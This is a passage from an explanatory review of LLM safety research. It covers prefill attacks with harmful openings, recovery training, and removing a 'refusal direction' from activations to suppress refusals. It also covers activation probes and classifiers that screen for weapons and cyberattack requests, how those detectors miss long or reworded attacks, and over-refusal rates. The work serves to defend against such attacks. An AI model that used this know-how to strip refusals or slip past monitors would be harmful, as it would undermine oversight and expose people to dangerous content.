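The probe stayed close to 100% for passages of up to 2,500 tokens. The rethinking version also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model. Without rethinking, the model refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but with it the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500.

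These percentages measure different abilities. The unmodified and recovery-trained models had to write a refusal within 50 tokens, which a program detected by searching for stock phrases. The probe only had to recognize existing harmful text. Separate classifiers are also good at this. One from IBM caught 95.6% to 99.6% of the same replies. The probe's advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and needs less computation. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the replies to XSTest's harmless requests and no more than 1.8% on any of seven ordinary benchmarks, while IBM's classifier wrongly flagged 8.6% on XSTest. The probe reuses computation from the reply, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds at any length. A separate classifier takes nearly 500 milliseconds to read a reply of 10,000 tokens.

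The signal also survived fine-tuning better than recovery training did. After 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate on replies that began with 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught more than 99% after 1,000 steps, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful replies. The model evidently kept most of its ability to recognize harm after it had largely stopped refusing.

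With Any-Depth Alignment, some harmful text may reach the user before the next check, and the probe needs access to activations. A provider can run the probe on its own servers, but anyone with a downloaded copy of the model can leave it out.

### Suppressing unsafe tokens throughout a reply

Training without recovery examples can also affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of the examples in direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of preference training. DPO trains the model to favour a safe reply over an unsafe reply to the same request. A reference model, normally a fixed copy of the model from before training, limits how much the model changes.

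The researchers' method, Staged-Competence, presents the easy examples first. To rate an example, they let the untrained model answer the request and compare its answer with the two given replies:

m = cos(own answer, safe reply) − cos(own answer, unsafe reply),

where cos is a measure of similarity in meaning. A high m means that the model already leans towards the safe reply, so the example is easy. They sort the examples by m and divide them into three stages. Within each stage, the program draws from a pool that starts with the easiest examples and grows quickly at first, reaching about 71% of the stage's examples by halfway. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference for the next.

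Kumar and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters whose safety training others had removed. To see how deep the effect went, they measured the suppression of each token in 200 unsafe replies:

δ(t) = log π_unaligned(yₜ | x, y<ₜ) − log π_aligned(yₜ | x, y<ₜ).

If training lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.005, a hundredfold reduction, δ is ln 100, or about 4.6. A value of zero means training has not changed the token's probability. Unlike a divergence, δ shows whether the unsafe token itself has become less likely.

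Total suppression over the first 128 tokens was about three times as large with Staged-Competence as with standard DPO. The gain lasted well past the opening. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence, which means that standard DPO made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely and Staged-Competence made it about 8,100 times less likely.

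These factors overstate the practical difference because suppression covers only the exact words of the recorded replies, and a model can express the same harmful content in other words. Some of the increase may also come from updating the reference model, because each update lets the model move further from where it began. When replies started with 20 harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell substantially, from 41.6% to 29.1% for the Llama model, from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen and from 34.2% to 15.3% for Yi. But the models still continued many of the harmful replies.

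The method used the same number of training steps as standard DPO for two models and fewer for the third. MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points, and over-refusal stayed close to zero.

### How far deeper training reaches

Recovery training weakens as the bad opening gets longer. Lyu and colleagues repeated the training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, always with 50 harmful tokens in the training examples. The attack success rate was 3.8% when the test replies began with 25 harmful tokens, 9.0% with 50, 13.2% with 75 and 20.9% with 100. Without recovery examples, it was between 75% and 85% at every length. The training therefore helped a great deal, but it did not teach the model a general rule to stop whenever a reply turns harmful. Zhang and colleagues, whose results at 500 tokens also suggest this, conclude that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the reply.

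Harmful text can also appear later, after the model has begun to refuse. The recovery-trained model of Lyu and colleagues failed 18.4% to 34.3% of the time in that case. They reduced this to between 2.7% and 5.9% by placing the harmful text at 32 random positions in each training refusal and training on the position where the model was most likely to continue it. Each kind of training mainly protected against the situation it covered. The second kind did not improve the model's handling of bad openings, where the failure rate still reached 21.2% at 100 tokens.

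The benefit also varies between models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) took a defence developed mainly against manipulative prompts and tested it on replies with bad openings of 5 to 25 tokens. With the defence, average attack success across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% for three of the models, so it must have averaged at least 46% for the other two. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that recent open-weight models remained vulnerable to bad openings and that larger models were no more robust.

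RECAP is the strongest evidence that training can do more than postpone the failure. When Peng and colleagues replaced a model's entire reasoning with unsafe reasoning, the two models they trained still gave safe final answers 98.1% and 96.5% of the time. However, those models could write the final answer afresh, whereas a model without separate reasoning has to break off in the middle of its answer to recover. *SAVeR²* (2026), another method for reasoning models, reports a high divergence from the base model throughout replies to harmful requests and a low one on general tasks. This shows that the training changed the later tokens, but not whether it made them safer.

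*ShallowDefend* (2026) makes use of the fact that safety training acts early in a reply. The model first writes a short assessment of the request and decides whether to answer, and the rest of the reply follows from that decision. The divergence peaks near the decision and then fades. The method replaces a habitual apology with an explicit judgement, but the reply still depends on a few tokens. The safeguard works only if the model writes those tokens itself.

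Current evidence suggests that deeper training makes a bad opening much less likely to succeed and increases the number of harmful tokens an attack needs, but does not remove the weakness. Repeated checks come closer to removing it because they work equally well anywhere in a reply, though they protect hosted models far better than open-weight ones.

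## One direction in a model's activations that governs refusal

A probe can detect harmful text from a model's activations, and changing those activations can control whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues showed this in 2024 by adding and removing a single refusal direction in each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Later researchers have confirmed that such directions exist but dispute that there is only one, and some separate refusing a request from recognizing that it is harmful.

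### Calculating the direction

The usual method is called difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the same layer and token position each time, and average each set. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each request, such as its topic, and leaves what distinguishes the two sets. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic:

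| Request | Activations |
|---|---|
| Harmful request A | (5, 4, 1) |
| Harmful request B | (3, 6, 1) |
| Harmless request C | (0, 2, 2) |
| Harmless request D | (2, 0, 0) |

The harmful average is (4, 5, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1, 1), so their difference is r = (3, 4, 0). Dividing r by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives a vector of length 1, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The distance that activations x extend along this direction is x · r̂, which is found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

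A new harmless request with activations (2, 1, 3) extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along the direction. Adding r changes the activations to (5, 5, 3), which extend 7. A new harmful request with activations (5, 5, 2) also extends 7. Removing the direction means subtracting that whole component:

x − (x · r̂) r̂ = (5, 5, 2) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2).

The result extends 0 along the direction. The third number stays the same in both operations because the direction does not involve it.

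Adding r shifts all activations by the same amount, whereas removal subtracts a different amount from each so that its component along r is always zero. Harmless requests in this example average 1.4, not zero, so removal deletes the information this direction carries rather than simply making a harmful request resemble a harmless one.

### Testing the direction both ways

A model's activations can differ along a direction between harmful and harmless requests without that difference affecting the reply. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the effects of adding and removing the refusal direction. Adding it was enough to cause a refusal, as when the model declined to list the benefits of yoga. Removing it prevented most refusals of harmful requests, which showed that those refusals depended on it.

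*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeated the test on newer models and found the same effects from adding and removing the direction. In its tests, the direction affected whether the model answered but not what it knew. Removing the direction barely changed the probability of the correct letter on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. But it made the model less likely to refuse when it had to answer in its own words.

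Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction caused little change on most tests of ordinary ability, except TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points across seven models.

The Llama-2 models were an exception to the main result. Their default system prompt, a text that precedes the conversation, tells the model to avoid harmful content. With the refusal direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter version had an attack success rate of 79.9% without this prompt but only 22.6% with it. The Qwen models showed no comparable drop. Llama-2 may have been following the written instruction through a mechanism that did not depend on the removed direction. The system prompt offers little practical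 protection, since anyone who can remove a direction from an open-weight model can also leave out the prompt.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concerned safety or content rules, such as those on hate speech, crime and professional advice. The other five covered requests beyond the model's abilities, questions that treated it as a person, incomplete requests, unanswerable requests, and harmless requests that the model wrongly refused.

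Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between pairs of the 11 directions in Gemma-2-9B, it was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to angles of about 66 to 53 degrees, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because different samples of the same kind of request gave directions with a similarity of 0.96 or more. But the 11 directions were still far more similar than chance would produce. Two random vectors in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

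Joad and colleagues compared the directions by adding each one while the model responded to 200 requests. They had chosen the requests so that the unmodified model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The share of correct decisions stayed close to 50% because justified and mistaken refusals rose equally. Most directions had the same effect in the Llama and Qwen models, but the one for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Steering this strong makes a model refuse nearly everything, which could hide differences between the directions, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths.

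The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. When a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests was asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it did not understand and needed more context. A language-model judge sorted the refusals by stated reason. In Gemma, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person always produced refusals that cited the model's limitations, while the direction for professional advice always produced appeals to safety or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama, where safety was the most common reason even for the personhood direction.

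Removing the directions gave less uniform results. According to Joad and colleagues, removing the general safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for the kinds of refusal unrelated to safety. On a pooled set of requests, removing the same direction turned only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. This is hard to reconcile with the first result. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals into answers. A "single" direction may therefore work well partly because it averages over several kinds of refusal.

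Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to explain why the directions had similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents activations as combinations of many features, with only a few active at once. Many kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, and each also had its own features associated with its subject or style. Adding any of the directions increased activity in the shared core, which would explain why they all caused refusals.

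Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, ran a smaller experiment that isolates the effect on wording. They asked Gemma-2-9B for its hidden instructions, which it already declined to reveal, usually by describing itself as a language model. When they added the direction for harmful requests, the model still declined at least 80% of the time, but words and phrases about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same length, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16. Adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests changed the wording much less.

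Khindkar and Povarova also switched off autoencoder features associated with each kind of request. Switching off the harm features reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but refusals to reveal the hidden instructions stayed at 100%. With the features for questions about the model switched off instead, the rates were 95% and 35%, respectively. They conclude that the direction found by difference of means is a mixture of components. They calculated each direction from only 10 requests of each kind and worked with one model family, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

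### Cones of directions

Difference of means produces one vector for a given layer and position, so it cannot show how many other vectors would have the same effect. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others by optimization. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made refusal more likely, and removing it made refusal less likely while leaving replies to harmless requests almost unchanged.

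They then looked for whole sets of such vectors. A set begins with N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N and includes every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. If all these combinations control refusal, the set is a refusal cone. With two vectors, it looks like the quarter of a sheet of paper between two arrows at right angles, and any arrow drawn between them also works. A cone with two or more dimensions therefore contains infinitely many refusal directions.

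Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in smaller models. The five-dimensional cones are therefore weaker evidence than those with fewer dimensions.

A model can have many refusal directions without having as many separate mechanisms. At the layer where researchers remove a direction v, the component along any perpendicular direction r stays the same. But a neuron in a later layer might respond to v and write its output along r. Removing v would then silence the neuron and shrink the component along r. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

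They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one from the activations doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other in any layer. They added this condition to their search and found several refusal directions that barely affected one another or the difference-of-means direction. Each new direction tended to have less effect than the last, but all had more effect than a random vector. Removing several together suppressed refusal more than removing one, as one would expect if they belonged to separate mechanisms.

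An optimizer might also find directions that work under intervention but that the model doesn't use when it reads ordinary text. The researchers partly addressed this concern by showing that changes to a request could reduce activity along one of the independent directions, but this doesn't show that the model relies on that direction for normal requests. They also optimized every direction towards the same example replies, which may have made the directions more alike than the model's mechanisms are.

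### Recognizing harm without refusing

The model usually refuses the harmful requests used to calculate a refusal direction, so those requests alone can't separate harmfulness from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests. The prompt then continues for a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the same request resembled those the model accepted. The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from the earlier position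 and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make the model refuse.

To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, the team appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

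This test is less conclusive about the refusal direction than about the harmfulness direction. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's LessWrong post, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words of refusal, whose meaning depends on the context. "No" is one of these words, so the direction might have produced it regardless of the model's judgement of harm. The researchers expected a mixture of refusals and answers similar to "No" if the forced choice were removed.

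*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B the two were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in some late layers, so someone who studied only the middle layers could easily mistake them for one direction. Successful manipulative prompts weakened the refusal signal, the harmfulness signal, or both. Even when the model's activations did not represent a prompt as harmful, they showed signs of harm once the model began to write the reply. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that in some languages other than English, models represented a request as harmful but did not refuse it.

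The two abilities may also develop at different times. *Harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory post on LessWrong, extracted harmfulness directions from copies of the OLMo model saved during training. Directions from late in its initial training, before instruction training, had a modest effect on the finished model. Those from any later stage worked much better. Safety training probably strengthens a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that has already begun to form in the base model, and connects it to refusal. If so, breaking that connection may leave the distinction intact. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal judgement of harm, which makes that judgement a promising signal for a detector.

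### Which claims conflict

The experimental result of Arditi and colleagues is compatible with all these findings. A vector averaged over many harmful requests can lie inside a cone, combine several components, and include information about both harm and refusal, and adding or removing it will still change the model's behaviour. The independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues conflict with the stronger claim that all refusal passes through this one direction, as do the refusals that survived in the experiments by Joad and colleagues and in Llama-2 with its system prompt.

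The finding that 11 directions act alike is compatible with the existence of several independent mechanisms, because the first finding comes from adding directions and the second mainly from removing them. If several mechanisms can each cause refusal, activating any one of them makes the model refuse, while disabling one leaves the others working. Similar effects from adding directions are therefore weak evidence of how many mechanisms lead to refusal.

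Researchers disagree more directly about which directions vary. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk while refusal directions are more consistent. Joad and colleagues found that refusal directions differ considerably. The results conflict partly because Joad and colleagues' 11 kinds of refusal include some unrelated to harm, and the safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest. Their method also compares requests that deserve refusal with harmless ones, so each direction may contain information about the subject of the requests as well as the decision to refuse. The two teams would need to use the same requests and models to find out how much disagreement remains.

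### Steering as a defence

Adding the refusal direction is an inexpensive safeguard for a provider, since it requires no training and only one vector addition at each token. The difficulty is over-refusal. In a simplified model that refuses whenever x · r̂ exceeds a threshold τ, adding a vector of length α along r̂ changes the rule to

x · r̂ + α > τ, which is the same as x · r̂ > τ − α.

Adding the direction has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Suppose that τ is 5, a disguised harmful request scores 4, and a harmless question about how to kill a stuck computer program scores 4.2. The model answers both without steering and refuses both when α = 1.5. No value of α would make it refuse only the harmful one. Real models are more complicated, but Joad and colleagues measured a parallel rise in justified and mistaken refusals, as the rule predicts.

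A better direction can reduce over-refusal because it gives harmful and harmless requests more distinct scores. On XSTest, using the optimized direction of Wollschläger and colleagues led to more refusals of harmful requests than using the difference-of-means direction, at any given level of over-refusal. Finding this direction took more computation because it required repeated optimization, not just averages.

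Steering a model towards an unrelated goal can accidentally weaken its safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered a model to be more compliant or to write its output in JSON, a common data format. Before steering, a boundary in the model's activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Steering for compliance moved the activations for 60.8% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side, and steering for JSON did so for 58.2%. Developers who steer a deployed model for convenience would therefore need to retest its refusals.

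Another cost is less fluent text, since steering normally changes the activations at every token. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested whether fewer tokens would do. Their method, a form of Bernoulli sparse steering, makes a random choice at each position t:

h̃ₜ = hₜ + mₜ α v,

where hₜ stands for the activations, v is the steering direction, α is the strength, and mₜ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 1 the program steers every token, and with p = 0.5 it steers about half of them.

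In Llama-3.1-8B, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxic language that came from steering every token at the same strength. One likely reason is that later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so steering one token also affects those that follow. Making the text express fear or sadness took more steering, with over 75% of the full effect reached when about 70% of the tokens were steered. In Gemma-2-2B, steering more tokens increased both repetition and perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text).

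Steering half the tokens is a larger intervention than it sounds. A 300-token reply would need about 150 additions, and when Eshraghi and colleagues tuned the strength for each value of p, the best strength rose as they steered fewer tokens. The main benefit of steering fewer tokens is fluency, since adding a vector takes very little computation anyway. Their experiments used directions built from sparse-autoencoder features for toxicity and emotion, not the refusal direction. Steering a random half of the tokens may not be enough to make a model refuse, because refusal depends so heavily on the opening of a reply.

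The same study compared steering random tokens with steering a fixed block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start of the prompt. The program steered either the whole block or none of it. Random steering had a larger effect at the same steering probability p. This does not show that early tokens matter less, because with p = 0.5 and a block of 32, the program steers only 16 tokens on average and leaves half of the texts unsteered.

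Over-refusal requires a different solution, one that makes the model refuse when it recognizes harm instead of refusing more often in general. Chua and colleagues train a small adapter for this purpose. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions. For a harmful request, the training minimizes

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

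where m is the level that both should reach. If m were 0.3 and a request gave p_harm = 0.5 and p_ref = 0.1, the loss would be 0 + 0.2, so training would strengthen only the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both signals down. The method applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the reply, to cover cases where the model recognizes harm only while writing. Further terms train it on example refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

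This training cut the attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four kinds of manipulative prompt. It also reduced over-refusal below the level of the original models, which adding a fixed vector could not do. The training formula favours high values of both signals but doesn't make one depend on the other, so the link between them is indirect. Chua and colleagues designed the defence for attackers who can only send prompts, not for those who can fine-tune the model or edit its weights.

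## One neuron or one linear probe as a detector of harmful requests

A safeguard can read a model's activations for signs of harm without changing them. The smallest such detector uses a single neuron. Kazemi and colleagues at Apple studied seven aligned models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and found that changing one neuron suppressed most refusals in each. They also found that the neuron's unaltered value indicates fairly well whether a request is harmful. Google already uses larger detectors that read activations to screen requests to its Gemini models.

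### One neuron compared with a dedicated classifier

In all seven models, the neuron responds strongly to harmful requests at the fixed tokens between the request and the reply, and stays close to zero after harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, its average value at one of these tokens was 1.11 after harmful requests and 0.00 after harmless ones. It also stayed close to zero there when a user asked where to find "a murder of crows". The detector takes the neuron's most extreme value over these tokens and flags the request if it passes a threshold.

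Kazemi and colleagues tested the detector on XSTest, which contains 200 harmful requests and 250 safe ones. *XSTest* (2023) introduced the set to measure over-refusal, which it attributed to models' sensitivity to certain words. The set pairs safe and harmful requests that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). A detector that only looked for words like "kill" would do badly on it.

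The baseline was Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so it does not depend on the threshold for flagging requests.

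| Detector | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.950 | 0.848 | 90.2% | 0.969 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.834 | 0.949 | 90.2% | 0.975 |

The neuron caught more of the harmful requests but raised more false alarms, and overall accuracy was the same. It also needed much less computation, because the model computes the neuron's value anyway, about a third of the way through its layers.

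These figures somewhat overstate how well a single neuron detects harmful requests. Kazemi and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best results on XSTest, which a developer could not know in advance. Llama-3.1-8B also had the best detector of the seven models. In the other six, accuracy ranged from 79.1% to 84.2% and AUROC from 0.853 to 0.906.

Even before alignment training, the same neuron largely separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions in the base versions of four Qwen3 models. In three of these base models it responded to harmful words, such as "bomb", whereas in the aligned versions it responded just before the reply. As with the OLMo model, alignment training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

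However, ordinary instructions rarely mention bombs, so this was an easier test than XSTest. The neurons may also detect something narrower than harm. When Kazemi and colleagues ran the models on a large collection of general text, the neurons in four of the five Qwen3 models responded most strongly to sexually explicit or age-restricted material. The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responded to many kinds of restricted content, which may be why it was the best detector.

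### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Almost half of the requests in XSTest are harmful, but the share is far smaller in ordinary use, so a larger proportion of alarms would be false. The neuron's recall of 0.950 means that it caught 190 of the 200 harmful requests. If these were 84.8% of everything it flagged, it flagged about 224 requests. The other 34 were safe, which gives a false-alarm rate of 34 out of 250 safe requests, or 13.6%. The same calculation for Llama Guard 3 gives about 9 false alarms, or 3.6%.

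Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are not. The neuron flags 95 of the harmful ones and 13,586 of the others, so only 0.7% of its alarms are right. The table adds Llama Guard 3 and two lower false-alarm rates for comparison:

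| Detector | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, as on XSTest | 13.6% | 95 | 13,586 | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, as on XSTest | 3.6% | 83 | 3,596 | 2.3% |
| Neuron, if the rate were 1% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Neuron, if the rate were 0.05% | 0.05% | 95 | 50 | 66% |

Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms than XSTest, whose safe requests look unsafe by design. In Tsatsos's tests, detectors that read a whole layer instead of one neuron flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests from OR-Bench, which also sound dangerous, but only 0% to 3% of everyday instructions. The neuron's false-alarm rate may fall similarly, but even at 1% it would raise more than ten false alarms for every correct one. A provider that screens all its traffic therefore needs either a far lower false-alarm rate or an inexpensive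 way to check each alarm.

### Chaining a probe with a larger classifier

A linear probe uses all the numbers in a layer's activations instead of one. Its score is

w · x + b,

where x stands for the activations, w is a list of weights that training chooses from labelled examples, and b is a constant. A provider flags a request when the score passes a threshold. The refusal direction can serve as w, but a probe's weights usually come from training it to classify.

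Probes take very little compute to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built their system to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for requests and another for replies. Some attacks got past it by eliciting replies that looked harmless unless read together with the request. The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads both, which was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then reduced the compute by screening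 the traffic with a less demanding method.

In the final version, a probe scores the exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the program calls a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The probe never blocks an exchange by itself, so its threshold can be low enough to catch nearly every attack. During a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, which cleared about 109 of every 110 it received. The complete system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

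Training such a probe presents a difficulty, because it has to judge a reply that is still in progress while its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A reply that ends in dangerous instructions may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push up the scores of those sentences too. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm, and weight the training error at position t by

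wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position, the sum covers all positions s, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. If the averaged scores at three positions are −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.006, 0.047 and 0.947. In a harmful exchange, training then concentrates on the most suspicious passage and largely ignores the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, the weighting heavily penalizes a high score anywhere, which is useful because a single alarm stops the reply.

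On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe was almost as effective as the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two together did better than either alone. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe picks up different signs of harm.

Anthropic also paid people to attack each version. The testers looked for a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, a serious breach is a method that produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

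| System | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | Serious breaches found | Breaches per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 5.1 |

The saving in computation is better established than the gain in robustness. The final system was breached once in about 198,000 attempts. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the previous version, and the attempts were independent, that many attempts would produce 1.7 breaches on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. No tester found a way to make the final system answer all eight questions, although experts outside the paid programme had done this with the previous version.

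The 0.05% figure includes any correct refusals, so the false-refusal rate cannot be higher. Most of the refusals could still be mistakes. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful and the system refused every harmful one, only 2% of its refusals would be correct. Even so, the burden on users would be small, with about one mistaken refusal per 2,000 exchanges.

### Probes for Gemini

Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to detect because they closely resemble the everyday work of security professionals. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize such requests. They examined only what users send, not the model's replies.

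Kramár and colleagues chain a probe to a language model using two thresholds. The program accepts requests with a probe score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. When it sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. In scoring these errors, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare.

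A plain linear probe worked poorly on some kinds of input. It averaged its scores for all the tokens, so it could miss a short harmful request in a long document. Suppose that harmful tokens score 10 and all others score −1. With 50 harmful tokens, the average is 4.5 in a text of 100 tokens but almost −1 in a text of a million. The improved probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the length of the surrounding text matters much less.

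| Type of input | Error | Linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless requests | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
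| Known manipulative prompts | Misses | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model reworded | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Keeping only the highest token score can cause more false alarms on longer texts, because each extra token is another chance for one. One probe that did this caught all of the very long attacks but flagged 44% of the very long harmless requests. Training on long texts also solved the problem, but the training cost 22 times as much.

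The improved probe still needs a second stage, because with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and one harmful request in 1,000, only about one alarm in nine would be right. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini, but the paper gives no error rates from live use.

### Reading a signal and acting on it

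To refuse a harmful request, a model has to represent the request as harmful, that representation has to trigger a refusal, and the model has to write the refusal. A failure at any step can lead to a harmful reply. A detector needs only the first step, because a separate program handles the response. It can therefore keep working after refusal has failed, as the probe in Any-Depth Alignment did, provided that whoever runs the model also runs the detector.

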